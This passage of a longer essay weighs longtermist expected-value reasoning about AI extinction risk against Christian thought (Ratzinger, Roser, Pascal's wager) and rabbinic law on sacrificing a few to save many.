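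He considers four kinds of motive that the psychologist Charles Batson distinguishes. Self-interest doesn't move us to help future people, because they can do almost nothing for us. Altruism generally depends on sympathy, which is hard to feel for people who may never exist. Loyalty to a group weakens as the group grows, so people will usually put their family or nation ahead of all future generations. That leaves the wish to live up to a moral principle, but theorists disagree about what the principle is. Utilitarian calculations break down when the possible good and bad are nearly infinite. It is unclear how someone who doesn't exist can have rights, and contractualists cannot easily explain how we could make an agreement with the unborn. Kant found it puzzling that earlier generations should work on a building that only later ones will live in. People who aren't sure they owe the sacrifice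 will tend not to make it.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher calls this the "motivational problem". Love and solidarity normally depend on meeting people, but future people appear to us only as abstract recipients of benefits and harms. Wygnański adds in a later essay that earlier extensions of moral concern had an advantage, because people could see slavery and campaigners for animals can show footage of suffering, while nobody can film future harms.

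His remedy comes from Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, who held that salvation comes through the risen Christ and not through rational planning, so nobody can perfect the world within history. In an address to the Christian Academy in Prague, Ratzinger said that modern people like the goal of a better world because they can plan it. But he argued that nobody ever experiences this future world, "for the sake of which the present is being used up", because it always belongs to a later, unknown generation. He compared it to the fruit that draws back whenever Tantalus, in the Greek myth, reaches for it.

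For Ratzinger, the kingdom of God is nearer than any future date, because eternity can enter the present wherever people act with justice and love, and nothing good that they do is wasted. Wygnański finds in this a motive for caring about future people. A Christian who hopes for eternity belongs to one body with everyone who has lived or will live, and so can love people she will never meet without expecting thanks. Ratzinger also held that the dead remain bound to those who suffer on their account. If so, an AI engineer whose carelessness hurt people a century later could not be wholly at peace until the harm was healed, and would therefore have a stake in the future even after her death.

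As pope, Ratzinger returned to the subject in *Spe salvi* (2007), his encyclical on hope. He argued that modern thinkers had turned Christian hope into faith in progress, which Marx then made into a political programme. In his view, technical knowledge accumulates but moral goodness does not, because each generation has to choose it afresh. Anyone who promises a good society that will last for ever therefore forgets human freedom, and a structure that could guarantee such a society would abolish freedom and so would not be good.

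Benedict was writing about politics, but the passage also applies to a part of longtermism that most religious critics miss. Forethought and others think advanced AI could make a set of values permanent, and they worry mainly about bad ones. Benedict's argument counts against locking in good values as well. It doesn't count against preventing a permanent tyranny, because such a tyranny would take away the freedom he wanted to protect.

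### Does the Tantalus argument work?

The argument fails if taken literally. If humanity survives, people will be alive in the year 3000, and that year will be their present. The argument is strong only against the ideal of a perfect society for which every generation must suffer and which none will reach.

Longtermism comes closer to this than its defenders might like. On Riedener's figures, humanity has 10 million lifespans of 100 years ahead of it. After a thousand of those lifespans, 99.99 per cent of the future lives would still be to come, so by the same calculation the people of that time should also put the future first, as should their successors.

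Longtermists have two answers. The first is that the total counts every ordinary life along the way, so its value doesn't depend on anybody reaching a perfect state at the end. This is a good answer, and it separates longtermism from the utopias Ratzinger had in view. The second is Toby Ord's claim that the present is unusual. He calls it the precipice, a dangerous period that will end once humanity learns to manage its own power. If he is right, the heavy sacrifices fall on a few generations and later ones enjoy the result. If each new technology brings its own danger, the period never ends, and Ratzinger's complaint about using up the present still largely applies.

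### What a resemblance can prove

Even an exact comparison with religion would not show that longtermism is false. Moynihan accepted the comparison and thought it did longtermism credit. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply from inside the rationalist and effective altruist community, notes that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. If working together for a better world makes a community a religion, Brennan is all for religion. One effective altruist has made a similar argument against Torres, tracing Torres's complaints about progress to old Catholic and Anglican polemics against Calvinists, though some readers took this for satire. Neither genealogy refutes its target, because a belief with dubious origins can still be true.

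The label also gives no information about how likely a catastrophe is. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster, blamed an "apocalypse cult", meaning people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Torres regards the two camps as related. But if they share a faith, it cannot explain why Andreessen expects abundance and Yudkowsky expects extinction. They disagree about how machines will behave, which does not depend on people's hopes or fears.

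The charge that longtermism substitutes for religious hope is most useful, though, as a warning that hope and dread can distort an estimate. The probabilities in the longtermist case for AI work rest heavily on judgement, and a person who longs for a transformed world, or has built a career on preventing the world's destruction, has a reason to find the stakes enormous. This is a reason to ask people outside the movement to check the figures, and it applies equally to the figures of investors who stand to make money if the danger turns out to be small.

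Brennan's more direct defence is that the real disagreement is factual. People who think AI could drive humanity extinct within 30 years worry about AI, while others worry about climate change. Brennan also says that few people rearrange their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance, since those who fear AI generally expect it well before 2100. This fairly describes what motivates them, but it doesn't help with the donor's choice, where the tiny number is the chance that her gift makes the difference. It also leaves out the disagreement about whether unborn people count, which no fact about AI would settle.

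Other scholars object to grouping these beliefs together. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL idea is highly polemical and leaves out strands of AI's history that don't fit. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some of the assumptions it identifies, such as that human minds are not unique, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Torres replies that the movement is dangerous enough to be worth getting upset about.

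### The critics' own last things

Torres also predicts catastrophe. They expect any attempt to realise the techno-utopian vision to end in human extinction, and have written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if technology keeps developing at its present rate. Their remedy is to slow or halt technological innovation. By the method used in *Truthdig*, this looks like an eschatology because it has both a doom and a remedy. The fair response is to ask for evidence, and longtermists are entitled to the same response.

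Christian critics have more to explain. Carter calls the singularity silly but expects Christ to return, and readers who believe in neither will want to know the difference. Ratzinger answers that if God brings about the final state, no human being has to produce it, so nobody may sacrifice other people to get there. Christians also hope for the dead, while longtermism offers nothing to people who have already died, such as a child who died of malaria in 1900. As Pope Benedict XVI, Ratzinger argued in *Spe salvi* that there can be no full justice without the resurrection, because no future society, however happy, undoes what past victims suffered.

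The two hopes do ask and promise different things, but that is not evidence that the Christian one is true, and a critic who warns longtermists that a comforting belief may be false has to accept the same warning. Belief in heaven has not always led people to care for the present, either. Marx complained that religion consoled the poor when they should have been changing their conditions. Christians also cannot treat every catastrophe as the promised end. In *Called to Share the Father’s Love for Humanity’s Future*, Wygnański warns against presenting a self-inflicted extinction as the final tribulation in scripture, since that would make a human failure look like God's plan. Whether providence rules out such an extinction is a separate dispute.

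### Using up the present

Bostrom once wrote that the worst wars and plagues in history are "mere ripples" on the great sea of life. Torres quotes the phrase as proof that longtermists trivialise atrocity, but Bostrom also called these events tragic for the people they strike. His point was that they had not significantly changed the total of human happiness and suffering or decided the long-term fate of the species. Still, any large enough goal makes present suffering look small, whether the goal is a galaxy of happy people or the kingdom of God as imagined by believers impatient to bring it about.

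Brennan replies that large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between present and future people, and that good opportunities to help the future may run out. Feeding and educating people now also generally helps later generations. This account of current spending should reassure anyone who thinks longtermists are taking all the money from malaria programs. But the division depends on the funders' judgment and on how many opportunities they find. If they found more good ways to reduce extinction risk, strong longtermism would imply that they should move the money for present people there too.

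### Can secular hope move people?

Torres and Wygnański seem to disagree about how strongly longtermism motivates people. Torres fears that it inspires a zeal that could excuse almost anything, while Wygnański finds it too abstract to move people to modest sacrifices. Both could be right if it moves a few people strongly and most people hardly at all. The friend who introduced Wygnański to effective altruism described the difficulty by saying that its educated, graph-loving supporters are good at winning over people like themselves.

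His problem may matter less for AI than for any other cause. Someone who expects dangerous systems within 30 years is afraid for herself and her children, so her concern doesn't have to extend across centuries.

Psychologists could test his claim about the more distant future. They could pay a group of Catholics for their time and invite them to give part of the payment to work against extinction. Some would first read the expected-value argument, some would read about their communion with people not yet born, and some would read neither. If Wygnański is right, those who read about communion would give the most and would be the most willing to keep giving as the gift became more costly. A parallel experiment with unbelievers could use the secular reasons he lists: that humanity may be unique in the cosmos, that we can repay earlier generations only by helping later ones, and that much of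 what we value now depends on expecting other people to come after us. If those reasons motivated unbelievers as well as communion motivated Catholics, secular ethics would have more ways to motivate concern for the distant future than he thinks.

The little evidence Wygnański mentions fits poorly with his argument. A chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* reports that religious affiliation is associated with favouring one's own group. He attributes this to fundamentalist forms of Christianity, and he may be right, but then the experiment would have to measure what kind of Christian each participant was.

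## Christians who accept expected-value reasoning

Some Christians calculate as effective altruists do, citing the same scriptures as the critics. The philosopher Lara Buchak, a Christian, wrote the foreword to the essay collection *Effective Altruism and Religion* (Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer 2022). When she first heard of effective altruism, she assumed it was a Christian movement, because its members seemed to be trying to love their neighbours. She later found that many Christians distrusted it, often because counting lives saved per dollar seemed to them to treat humanity as a mass to be weighed and measured.

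One of the editors, the philosopher Dominic Roser, defends the counting in his own chapter, *Effective Altruism as Egyptian Gold for Christians*. The title comes from Augustine, who compared the true ideas of pagans to the gold the Israelites carried out of Egypt and put to better use.

### The case for counting

Roser argues that anyone who loves people in need wants her help to reach them, and so has a reason to care how much good each gift does. He estimates that a generous person can perhaps double or triple her efforts, while choosing a better use for them can sometimes multiply the benefit by ten or a hundred. He thinks that passing up such a gain when it requires no extra sacrifice shows a lack of compassion. He also suspects that Christians like moral rules partly because obeying them lets people feel blameless. In Matthew 25, however, Jesus condemns people for neglecting the hungry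 and the sick, not for killing anyone.

Roser then wrote *All the Lives You Can Change* (2026) with David Zhang and J. D. Bauman, the director of Effective Altruism for Christians. In *Announcing All the Lives You Can Change*, Bauman presents choosing causes by evidence as a way of loving God and neighbour. The book argues from the equal worth of every person. Jesus says that God has numbered the hairs on each head, so when a million people die, God sees "a million tragedies" and not a statistic. An enthusiastic *Book review* by a non-Christian effective altruist quotes the book's best argument, that for the 513,434th victim it makes all the difference whether people with the power to help set out to save many or only a few. This is a good answer to the complaint about weighing humanity as a mass, because the number stands for individual people. But the 513,434th victim is someone who is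 going to die, so the argument doesn't yet apply to people who may never be conceived.

Stewardship adds a reason to take risks. Luke and Matthew tell versions of a parable in which a master entrusts money to his servants, counted in minas in Luke and talents in Matthew, and goes away. *The Parable of the Talents*, a post from Effective Altruism for Christians, compares the two. In Luke, a servant who turns one mina into ten is warmly praised and given ten cities, while one who makes five gets five cities and no recorded praise. A third hides his mina, and it is taken from him. The post takes this as some support for seeking the highest return, but warns against building a whole ethic on two passages.

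The parable supports the donor's second option less than it seems to. In Matthew, the master gives identical praise to the servant who turns five talents into ten and the one who turns two into four, which suggests that he cares about diligence as much as totals. He also tells the idle servant that he should at least have left the money with the bankers, so a small, safe return would have been acceptable. No servant stakes everything on a long shot, so we can't tell how the master would have responded to one who did.

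### What they say about the long term and AI

The YouTube channel Apologetics Squared makes the boldest Christian case for longtermism in *Christians should be longtermists*. It compares future people to the widows and orphans of the Bible, who could not speak for themselves. At present birth rates, about 130 billion people will be born in the next thousand years, more than the 117 billion who have ever lived. If a meteor were going to hit Earth in a century, the channel says, the choice between deflecting it and sending humanitarian aid would plausibly depend on how many people each would save.

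Christians have a special reason to doubt this, since they expect Jesus to return, possibly soon. The channel replies by comparing their situation to a video game. A player who is told that only five turns remain should spend all her gold, but Christians have no such message, because Jesus said that nobody knows the hour. The channel also speculates that the median date for his return is about AD 4000, because the wait has already lasted 2,000 years and, with no other information, there is an even chance that at least half of it is over.

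At Riedener's population, the donor's second option saves one life in expectation for each year that history continues. If exactly 2,000 years remain, it saves only twice as many people as the first. But an expected-value reasoner has to average over all the possible dates. Suppose the chance of waiting at least another *t* years is 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + *t*), the simplest formula that gives the channel's median. Even if history is certain to end within a billion years, the average wait is about 26,000 years, so the second option is worth about 26,000 lives. Fewer than 1,400 of those come from the years before AD 4000. Most of the option's value depends on the small chance that Jesus does not return for a very long time.

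In *Christianity & Existential Risk*, Wohlever Sánchez observes that a Christian may doubt whether a machine could ever be conscious, but that an unconscious machine could still be dangerous. He argues that Christians worked to prevent nuclear war, so they need to identify a relevant difference between the two risks before they dismiss unfriendly AI. He repeats Bostrom's arithmetic and concludes that giving to reduce such risks is probably good, leaving aside what else the money could do. This leaves out the donor's whole problem, which is that her money could save a thousand people instead.

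Roser is more hesitant than either. He finds in the Bible a clear command to relieve suffering and oppression, and a less clear one to create good beyond that. He suggests that God may have kept some tasks for himself, and that steering the long-term course of history to its destined end might be "distinctly God's business". He also notes that the command in Genesis to fill the earth seems to require enough people, not as many as possible. In the same volume, as Roser and colleagues summarise it, Jakub Synowiec defines neighbours as people we can personally affect. That now includes everyone alive, but not people in the far future, because he thinks we lack the knowledge and power to treat them as neighbours. Riedener's Thomist case against extinction, also in that volume, doesn't rest on adding up lives either. The Christian scholars most sympathetic to effective altruism therefore accept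 its calculations mainly when the beneficiaries are already alive.

Christians who accept expected-value reasoning also keep moral limits, though Roser's are looser than a Catholic might expect. He denies that only consequences matter, since the Ten Commandments forbid kinds of action and forgiveness makes sense only if people can wrong one another. If everyone has a right to subsistence, the basic needs of a few can come before the lesser needs of many, even when meeting those lesser needs would do more good. Yet he also thinks that rules should sometimes give way, citing David, who ate the consecrated bread, and the Egyptian midwives, whom God rewarded after they lied to Pharaoh to protect Israelite babies.

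Roser expects rules to give way more often as technology and wealth raise the stakes of ordinary decisions. This is the riskiest part of his position, because a longtermist can describe almost any decision about AI as having enormous stakes. Christianity Today argues that long-term moral goals eclipsed the everyday ethics of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. If rules can give way when the stakes are high, Roser's position also needs a rule about who may decide that they are.

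### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), a French mathematician who helped to found the theory of probability, made the most famous religious use of expected value. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's Wager Revisited*, finds at least three versions in Pascal's notes, the *Pensées*. One uses no probabilities, and another treats the evidence for and against God as roughly equal. The version closest to longtermism runs like this:

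1. God exists or does not, and reason cannot settle which.
2. Everyone has to bet, because refusing to bet on God has the same result as betting against him.
3. If God exists, a person who bets on him gains eternal happiness, which is infinitely good.
4. If God does not exist, she loses some worldly pleasures, which have finite value.
5. Let *p* be the probability that God exists. The expected value of betting on God is *p* times infinity, minus a finite cost. That is infinite for any *p* above zero.
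6. Betting against God has at most a finite expected value, so she should bet on God.

Critics of Pascal's wager have long objected that some other possible god might punish the bettor. In *Pascal's Wager Makes Being an Atheist Supererogatory*, Brecka objects on moral grounds instead. He finds it unacceptable to suppose that people who do not bet on God miss out on an infinite good.

The donor's calculation has the same form, with 10¹⁷ lives in place of infinity. Because her possible gain is finite, another option with better odds can outweigh it, which could never happen for Pascal's bettor. But her position is worse in another respect, because she stakes the lives of a thousand other people, whereas Pascal asks people to stake their own pleasures for their own reward.

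### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a theory of choice fanatical if it ranks any chance of a prize, however small, above any sure good once the prize is large enough. Expected-value reasoning is fanatical whenever value has no upper limit. Pascal's bettor can avoid the problem by admitting that she doesn't want heaven infinitely much. Bostrom has pointed out that this reply isn't available to theories that add up value across people, because the total doesn't depend on how strongly anyone wants it.

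Fanaticism is hard to avoid, as Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas have argued with a chain of trades. An adapted version starts with the donor's thousand lives, saved for certain. A 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 looks better. Each further trade also looks better, since it multiplies the number of lives by ten and lowers the chance of saving them by only 1 per cent of its current value. After 1,833 trades, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 100 million. To avoid ending up there, a person has to refuse one of the trades, turning down ten times as many lives because the chance of saving them is slightly lower, or deny that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C.

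The chain shows that long odds alone don't make a gamble foolish, but it doesn't show that the donor should take hers. The prize at the end of the chain is a 1 followed by more than 1,800 zeros, while the donor's prize is only 10¹⁷.

One proposed remedy is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, but the verdict then depends on whether people decide separately or as a group. If a million people each faced the donor's choice, together they could lower the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, which nobody would ignore, although each of them would ignore her own share. They would also have given up a billion present lives to do it. Many people would still recoil at that, so the discomfort with the donor's second option cannot come only from its tiny odds.

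### Heaven and hell in the sum

If a Christian applies expected-value reasoning to everything and salvation has infinite value, the smallest increase in one person's chance of heaven outweighs every worldly benefit, including preventing an AI catastrophe. Under the standard arithmetic of infinity, all her options would again have equal expected value, since even a bednet might lead somebody to God. She can instead rank options by the chance of salvation they offer, but then she should give to missionaries before malaria prevention or AI safety. Refusing to compare infinite outcomes is hardly better. The essay *On infinite ethics* notes that a God deciding whether to create an infinite heaven or an infinite hell would not choose at random.

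Under expected-value reasoning, whether extinction is good or bad depends on doctrine about who is saved. If everyone reaches heaven, each birth adds an infinite good, and a believer has a stronger reason to prevent extinction than any secular longtermist. If most people go to hell, each birth is an expected loss. On that basis, *S-risk for Christians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "advocacy for annihilation" alongside evangelism among the avenues to explore. Hardly any Christians would accept this, usually because they believe that nobody may promote the death of the innocent, whatever the expected value.

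Roser responds that human reason may be unable to compare salvation with feeding people, so guidance would have to come from God. *All the Lives You Can Change* adds that conversion depends more on God and less on human action than feeding people does, so planning to save souls on a large scale is more God's job than ours. Brennan, an atheist, doubts this in a review, *Christians and effective altruism*, which argues that evidence about evangelism is not obviously harder to collect than evidence about AI safety, and that God presumably cares about malaria too. Brennan agrees that the Bible commands both evangelism and help for the poor. A Christian can rely on those commandments, but then they determine how she divides her money, and expected value only helps her spend each share well.

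### Providence and the longtermist

More fundamentally, Brennan asks why a believer in providence would be a longtermist at all. Christians think they know how history ends, and it does not end with a machine killing everyone. They also believe that the end begins a world of infinite goodness, so it would not be a loss of all value. The book's answer is that God may save humanity through human effort, as he worked through Mary's obedience and even Judas's treachery. Brennan responds that if God will certainly prevent extinction, a donor who works against it makes no difference to the result. Christians may still choose such work as God's instruments, but they can no longer justify it by its effects, as effective altruists justify their choices.

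Wohlever Sánchez offers a different answer, arguing that if God's control excused people from preventing extinction, it would also excuse them from fighting poverty. The parallel is weak, because God has allowed poverty but has never allowed human extinction. *How to communicate EA to the commonsense Christian* gives a better example, which is that Christians go to the doctor even if they regard sickness as God's will. The comparison works as long as they have not been promised a recovery, so it helps believers who think God may leave humanity free to destroy itself.

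A better reply focuses on the quality of the future rather than on extinction. God has allowed tyrannies and slavery, so believers have no grounds to assume he will prevent an oppressive order built on AI. Brennan recommends that Christians take this focus and worry about bad values becoming permanent and people gradually losing power to machines. Brennan also thinks that AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems safe goals, should look easier to Christians because they believe that moral truth exists independently of human minds. Christian teaching on sin suggests otherwise, since people often know what is right and do something else, and a machine might too.

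The believer could also admit she isn't certain about providence and include her degree of confidence in the calculation. On Riedener's figures, the second option is worth a billion lives if God guarantees nothing. It remains worth more than the thousand lives unless she is over 99.9999 per cent sure that God will prevent extinction. Few people are that sure of anything, so the calculation would override nearly every believer's trust in God. Roser sees a general tension here, writing in *Control or surrender* that effective altruism encourages control and Christianity encourages letting go. On that contrast, a Christian who treats her trust as a probability has already chosen control.

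## Whether numbers count when few are sacrificed for many

Trust in God does not tell a believer what to do when saving many people means abandoning or even killing a few. Rabbis and theologians have argued about such cases since antiquity, and their rulings bear on three separate questions:

- May people kill one person, or hand him over to killers, to save many?
- Must a rescuer who cannot reach everybody go where most people are?
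- How should anyone choose between reducing one danger and reducing another, when nobody knows who would benefit?

The donor's choice, like any decision to put AI ahead of malaria, raises only the question of dangers to people whom nobody can identify. Jewish and Christian authorities have discussed such dangers much less than killing, about which they are strictest, or rescue, about which they disagree.

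### A whole world

The best-known Jewish text on the value of a life is in the tractate Sanhedrin of the Mishnah, the law code that rabbis compiled around the year 200. In it, judges warn witnesses in capital trials that God created Adam alone to teach that whoever destroys one life has in effect destroyed a whole world, and whoever preserves one has preserved a whole world. The Hebrew text in Sefaria's *Rabbi Reiss on Self-Driving Cars* limits this to lives "of Israel", but important early manuscripts omit those words.

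The saying does not tell anyone how to compare one life with five. If each life is a world, five lives may be worth five worlds, and a longtermist can still multiply value by the number of lives. Or a whole world may be the greatest possible value, so that five lives are worth no more than one. The judges only meant to frighten a witness whose lie might get an innocent man executed.

Part of the same warning is closer to longtermism. In Genesis, God tells Cain that his brother's "bloods" cry out, and the Mishnah explains the plural as the blood of Abel and of his descendants. A false witness therefore answers for people who will now never be born. This makes a killing worse, but it doesn't create a duty to make the future population as large as possible. Counting descendants also strengthens the case for the donor's thousand. If everyone alive carries an equal share of humanity's future,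 a thousand people out of 10 billion carry one ten-millionth of it. That is ten times what the donor would save by lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, however long the future lasts. The assumption of equal shares is unrealistic, because populations partly make up for early deaths and family trees merge. But anyone who counts future people when valuing a lower risk of extinction also has to consider the thousand's descendants.

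### "Give us one of you"

The central case about killing comes from the Tosefta, a companion collection to the Mishnah. The Jerusalem Talmud, completed around 400, discusses it in a passage translated in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Terumot 8.4.11*. The discussion starts with a traveller carrying loaves that belong to the priests and must stay ritually pure. A non-Jew demands one loaf to defile and threatens to defile them all if the traveller refuses. Rabbi Eliezer tells the traveller to let him defile them all rather than hand one over, while Rabbi Joshua lets the traveller put one loaf on a rock in front of the man and keep the rest pure.

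No rabbi extends Joshua's compromise to people. If attackers stop a group of travellers and threaten to kill them all unless they hand over one person to be killed, the travellers must all die rather than surrender a single Jew. The Tosefta allows one exception, when the attackers name the person they want, as Joab did with Sheba son of Bichri. In the second book of Samuel, Sheba rebels against King David and flees to a walled town, which David's general Joab besieges. A wise woman persuades the townspeople to throw Sheba's head over the wall, and the army leaves.

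Two third-century rabbis disagreed about what this story permits. Resh Lakish held that a group may surrender a named person only if he deserves death, as the rebel Sheba did. Rabbi Yohanan held that it may do so even if he is innocent. Wilfand (2023), in *Jerusalem Talmud Terumot 8:11, 46b*, cites the scholar Saul Lieberman's view that they were arguing over whether Sheba could be surrendered because he was guilty or because the besiegers had demanded him in particular.

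Neither of them appeals to the size of the town. J. David Bleich (2010), in *Sacrificing the Few to Save the Many*, explains Yohanan's view on the grounds that members of a group have no right to select one of themselves for death. Once an enemy has singled out a man who will die in any case, those who hand him over have not made the selection. In the seventeenth century, Ephraim ha-Kohen of Vilna considered whether the permission to hand him over rests on a preference for the many. He decided that it doesn't, because the permission would also apply to a group of two if the enemy named one of them and would otherwise kill both.

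Resh Lakish's view is harsher, because if the town refuses to surrender an innocent man, he gains a few hours at most and then everybody dies. Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and codifier, still adopted it in his *Foundations of the Torah*. He added that even where the named man deserves death, teachers should not advise people in advance to give him up. Other medieval authorities, such as Menahem Meiri, followed Yohanan.

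The Talmud also tells of Ulla bar Qoshav, whom the Roman government was hunting. He took refuge in Lydda with Rabbi Joshua ben Levi, and soldiers surrounded the city and threatened to destroy it. Joshua persuaded Ulla to let himself be surrendered. The prophet Elijah, who had often visited Joshua, then stopped coming. When he returned after Joshua had fasted many times, he asked whether he should appear to informers. Joshua protested that he had followed the law, and Elijah asked whether that was a law for the pious. In the Talmud's account, Joshua acted lawfully and saved the city, but a better man would have refused to surrender Ulla.

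### An arrow in flight

Abraham Isaiah Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Hazon Ish after the title of his books, asked whether a bystander may deflect an arrow flying towards several people if it will then kill one person who was in no danger. Surrendering a man to killers is a cruel act that happens to save others, whereas deflecting an arrow is by its nature an act of rescue and kills only because someone happens to be standing on the other side. But the person who deflects the arrow kills directly, while people who surrender a victim leave the killing to somebody else. Karelitz left the question open. According to Chaim Jachter, in *Self Driving Cars* (2021), the question came from a Haifa taxi driver whose brakes failed on a hill and who steered away from a crowd into one man. In another version, he drove a bus, overturned it at the roadside and was the only one to die.

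Most later authorities would not divert the arrow. Eliezer Waldenberg, a rabbinical judge in Jerusalem, ruled that a person who cannot tell whose life is worth more must do nothing, whether one life is at stake or many. Bleich agrees, and Jachter reports that Bleich would forbid a driver heading for a group to swerve into one of its members to save the rest, even though that person would have died anyway. Asher Weiss wondered whether a bystander could hold a shield over the crowd and let the arrow bounce where it would, but he reached no conclusion. Yaakov Medan thinks common sense permits killing one to save five, and he reads the Talmud's rule as a rule for wartime.

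Rabbi Shaul Yisraeli applied the strict view in the early 1980s, after a building full of Israeli soldiers collapsed in Tyre, Lebanon. A smaller group survived on the upper floors and a larger group below. Engineers could reach the larger group in time only by destroying the upper floors and killing the people there. Yisraeli told the police that this was absolutely forbidden. Rescuers saved the smaller group and did not reach the larger one in time.

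Abraham Isaac Kook, the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Palestine under British rule, based the rule against killing one person to save several on the limits of human judgement. Five people seem worth more than one, but this is only an estimate, and a Jewish court may not execute anyone on the basis of an estimate. It cannot even convict a man found standing over a dying victim with a bloody sword unless witnesses saw the blow. Kook therefore thought numbers were too weak a reason to kill, but he let them guide rescue, because a rescuer does nothing to the person he passes by. By the same reasoning, a longtermist's estimates could guide donations but could not justify killing.

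Kook made an exception for the survival of the Jewish people as a whole, for which he thought an individual must give up his life. Bleich would forbid shooting down a plane like those that terrorists hijacked on 11 September 2001, because the passengers are innocent and even their last minutes count. Jachter replies, with an argument similar to Kook's, that the hijackers were attacking the country itself, and that a government at war may do what private people may not. A longtermist might extend this exception from the survival of a nation to the survival of humanity. Neither Kook nor Jachter does so, and both rely on the emergency powers of a king, a court or a government, which a charity or an AI company doesn't have.

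### Caiaphas and Aquinas

In John's gospel, the council in Jerusalem fears that if Jesus keeps attracting followers, the Romans will come and destroy the temple and the nation. Caiaphas, the high priest, answers that it is better for one man to die for the people than for the whole nation to perish. His advice fails the test that the Tosefta later set, even on Yohanan's lenient reading, because the Romans have not asked for Jesus or anyone else. Jesus's death also did not prevent what the council feared, since the Romans destroyed the temple about forty years later.

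John adds that Caiaphas was prophesying without knowing it, because Jesus would die for the nation and for God's scattered children. Christians therefore read Caiaphas's sentence both as wicked advice and as a summary of their faith. The second reading does not excuse the advice, since Jesus offers his own life and Caiaphas offers someone else's.

Aquinas argues in the *Summa Theologica* that it is never lawful to kill an innocent person. He thinks that public authorities may execute a criminal because crime damages the common good. But the lives of the just preserve and promote the common good, so killing them cannot serve it. This argument would answer Caiaphas only if losing one just person always hurt a community more than losing fifty, which Aquinas does not argue. His prohibition depends more on a claim he makes just before it, that we ought to love the nature God made in every human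 being, even a sinner.

He is more lenient towards people who take part in a killing without deciding on it. A judge may know privately that a defendant is innocent but have no means of discrediting the witnesses or passing the case to a higher court. Aquinas says that such a judge does not sin by sentencing the man on the evidence, because the false witnesses are the ones who kill him. Yohanan reasons in much the same way about a victim whom the enemy has already named. (Deaths that someone foresees without intending them come under the doctrine of double effect.)

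### Choosing whom to rescue

Jewish authorities who forbid killing a few people to save many usually do consider numbers when deciding whom to rescue. Jachter says that under Jewish law a doctor should certainly go to ten people on one street rather than two on another. Bleich holds that a rescuer must save as many people as he can, even if he has to abandon someone, because he is choosing people to rescue and is not choosing anyone to die.

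Yet Bleich also accepts an argument that points the other way. The Talmud describes two people in a desert with enough water for only one to reach safety. Rabbi Akiva lets the owner of the water drink it, while Ben Petura tells the two to share it and die together. Karelitz inferred that if the water belonged to a third person who was in no danger, even Akiva would have him divide it equally, though both travellers would then die. On this reasoning, every moment of life is infinitely valuable and all infinities are equal, so a lifetime for one traveller does not outweigh a few more hours for the other. Mosaic's *Finding an Answer in Jewish Law to the Ethical Problem* (2020) reports a similar argument from Reichman, a writer on Jewish law, who holds that a minute and a year of life have the same infinite value, which cannot be added up.

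Bleich concludes that nobody may ignore one victim's last hours, even to rescue many others completely. This is hard to reconcile with the duty he accepts to save as many people as possible. He may mean that a rescuer who can extend everyone's life must do so, and that numbers matter only when some people have to be left without any help. But then a doctor who could either cure ten of her hundred patients or give all hundred one more hour would have to choose the extra hour, and all hundred would die.

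The Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised a different doubt about numbers in "Who is Wronged?" (1967), a short reply to Philippa Foot. Foot had assumed that a doctor with a scarce drug ought to save five patients who each need a fifth of it rather than one patient who needs all of it. Anscombe imagined several people stranded on one rock and a single person on another. Someone takes the only boat to the single person, and the others drown. She argued that the rescuer has not wronged any of them, because he used the boat to save someone and did not owe its help to them in particular. They would be wronged only if he acted from contempt, for example because he looked down on poor people.

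Anscombe wrote that "because there are more of them" is a perfectly good reason for going to the larger group, but that a person who acts for some other decent reason does not act badly. Like new natural law theory, her view permits either of the donor's gifts, but unlike that theory, it lets the longtermist cite numbers as her reason.

John Taurek went further in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). He also considered a drug that could save either one man, David, or five strangers. David may use the drug to save himself if he owns it, and a friend of his may give it to him, so Taurek doubted that anyone is obliged to save the five just because there are more of them. If he had no special tie to any of the six, he would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. He argued that each of them stands to lose his own life, and nobody loses five lives. He would save five objects from a fire rather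 than one of equal value, but he cares about people because of what they lose by dying. Rabbi Joshua's traveller draws a similar line between objects and people when he gives up one loaf to keep the others. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), Judith Jarvis Thomson suspected that Taurek would toss a coin even to decide whether to steer a runaway tram away from five people and towards one.

Derek Parfit answered that suffering can be greater in total without any one person feeling the total. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon give a stronger answer to critics who object to totals. Suppose there is one person on each rock. Their claims balance, and a coin toss seems fair. Now a second person appears on the left-hand rock. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, he decides as if she were not there, and she can complain that her life made no difference. This answers Anscombe by identifying someone who is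 wronged without adding lives together, although some philosophers think the argument still involves hidden addition.

The argument assumes that individual claims are equal. Each of the thousand people the donor could help with the first option has a far stronger claim than anyone the second option might help, so there is no tie for the extra people to break.

### Dangers to people nobody can name

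Older Jewish law does take some unidentified people into account. The Mishnah forbids communities to ransom captives for more than their worth, and the Talmud offers two explanations, that high ransoms would burden the public and that they would encourage more kidnapping. On the second explanation, a community may have to leave a known captive unransomed to protect people who can't yet be identified.

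Ezekiel Landau, the chief rabbi of Prague in the eighteenth century, decided the other way in a case from London. A man had died after an operation for a bladder stone, and doctors wanted to open his body so that they could treat later patients better. Landau forbade it unless such a patient was already before them, because otherwise the mere possibility of illness would justify breaking almost any law. His ruling concerned when saving life overrides a prohibition, and a donor who gives to AI safety breaks none. But he feared that if future needs counted as emergencies, there would be no natural limit to what they could justify, and longtermists have not found such a limit either.

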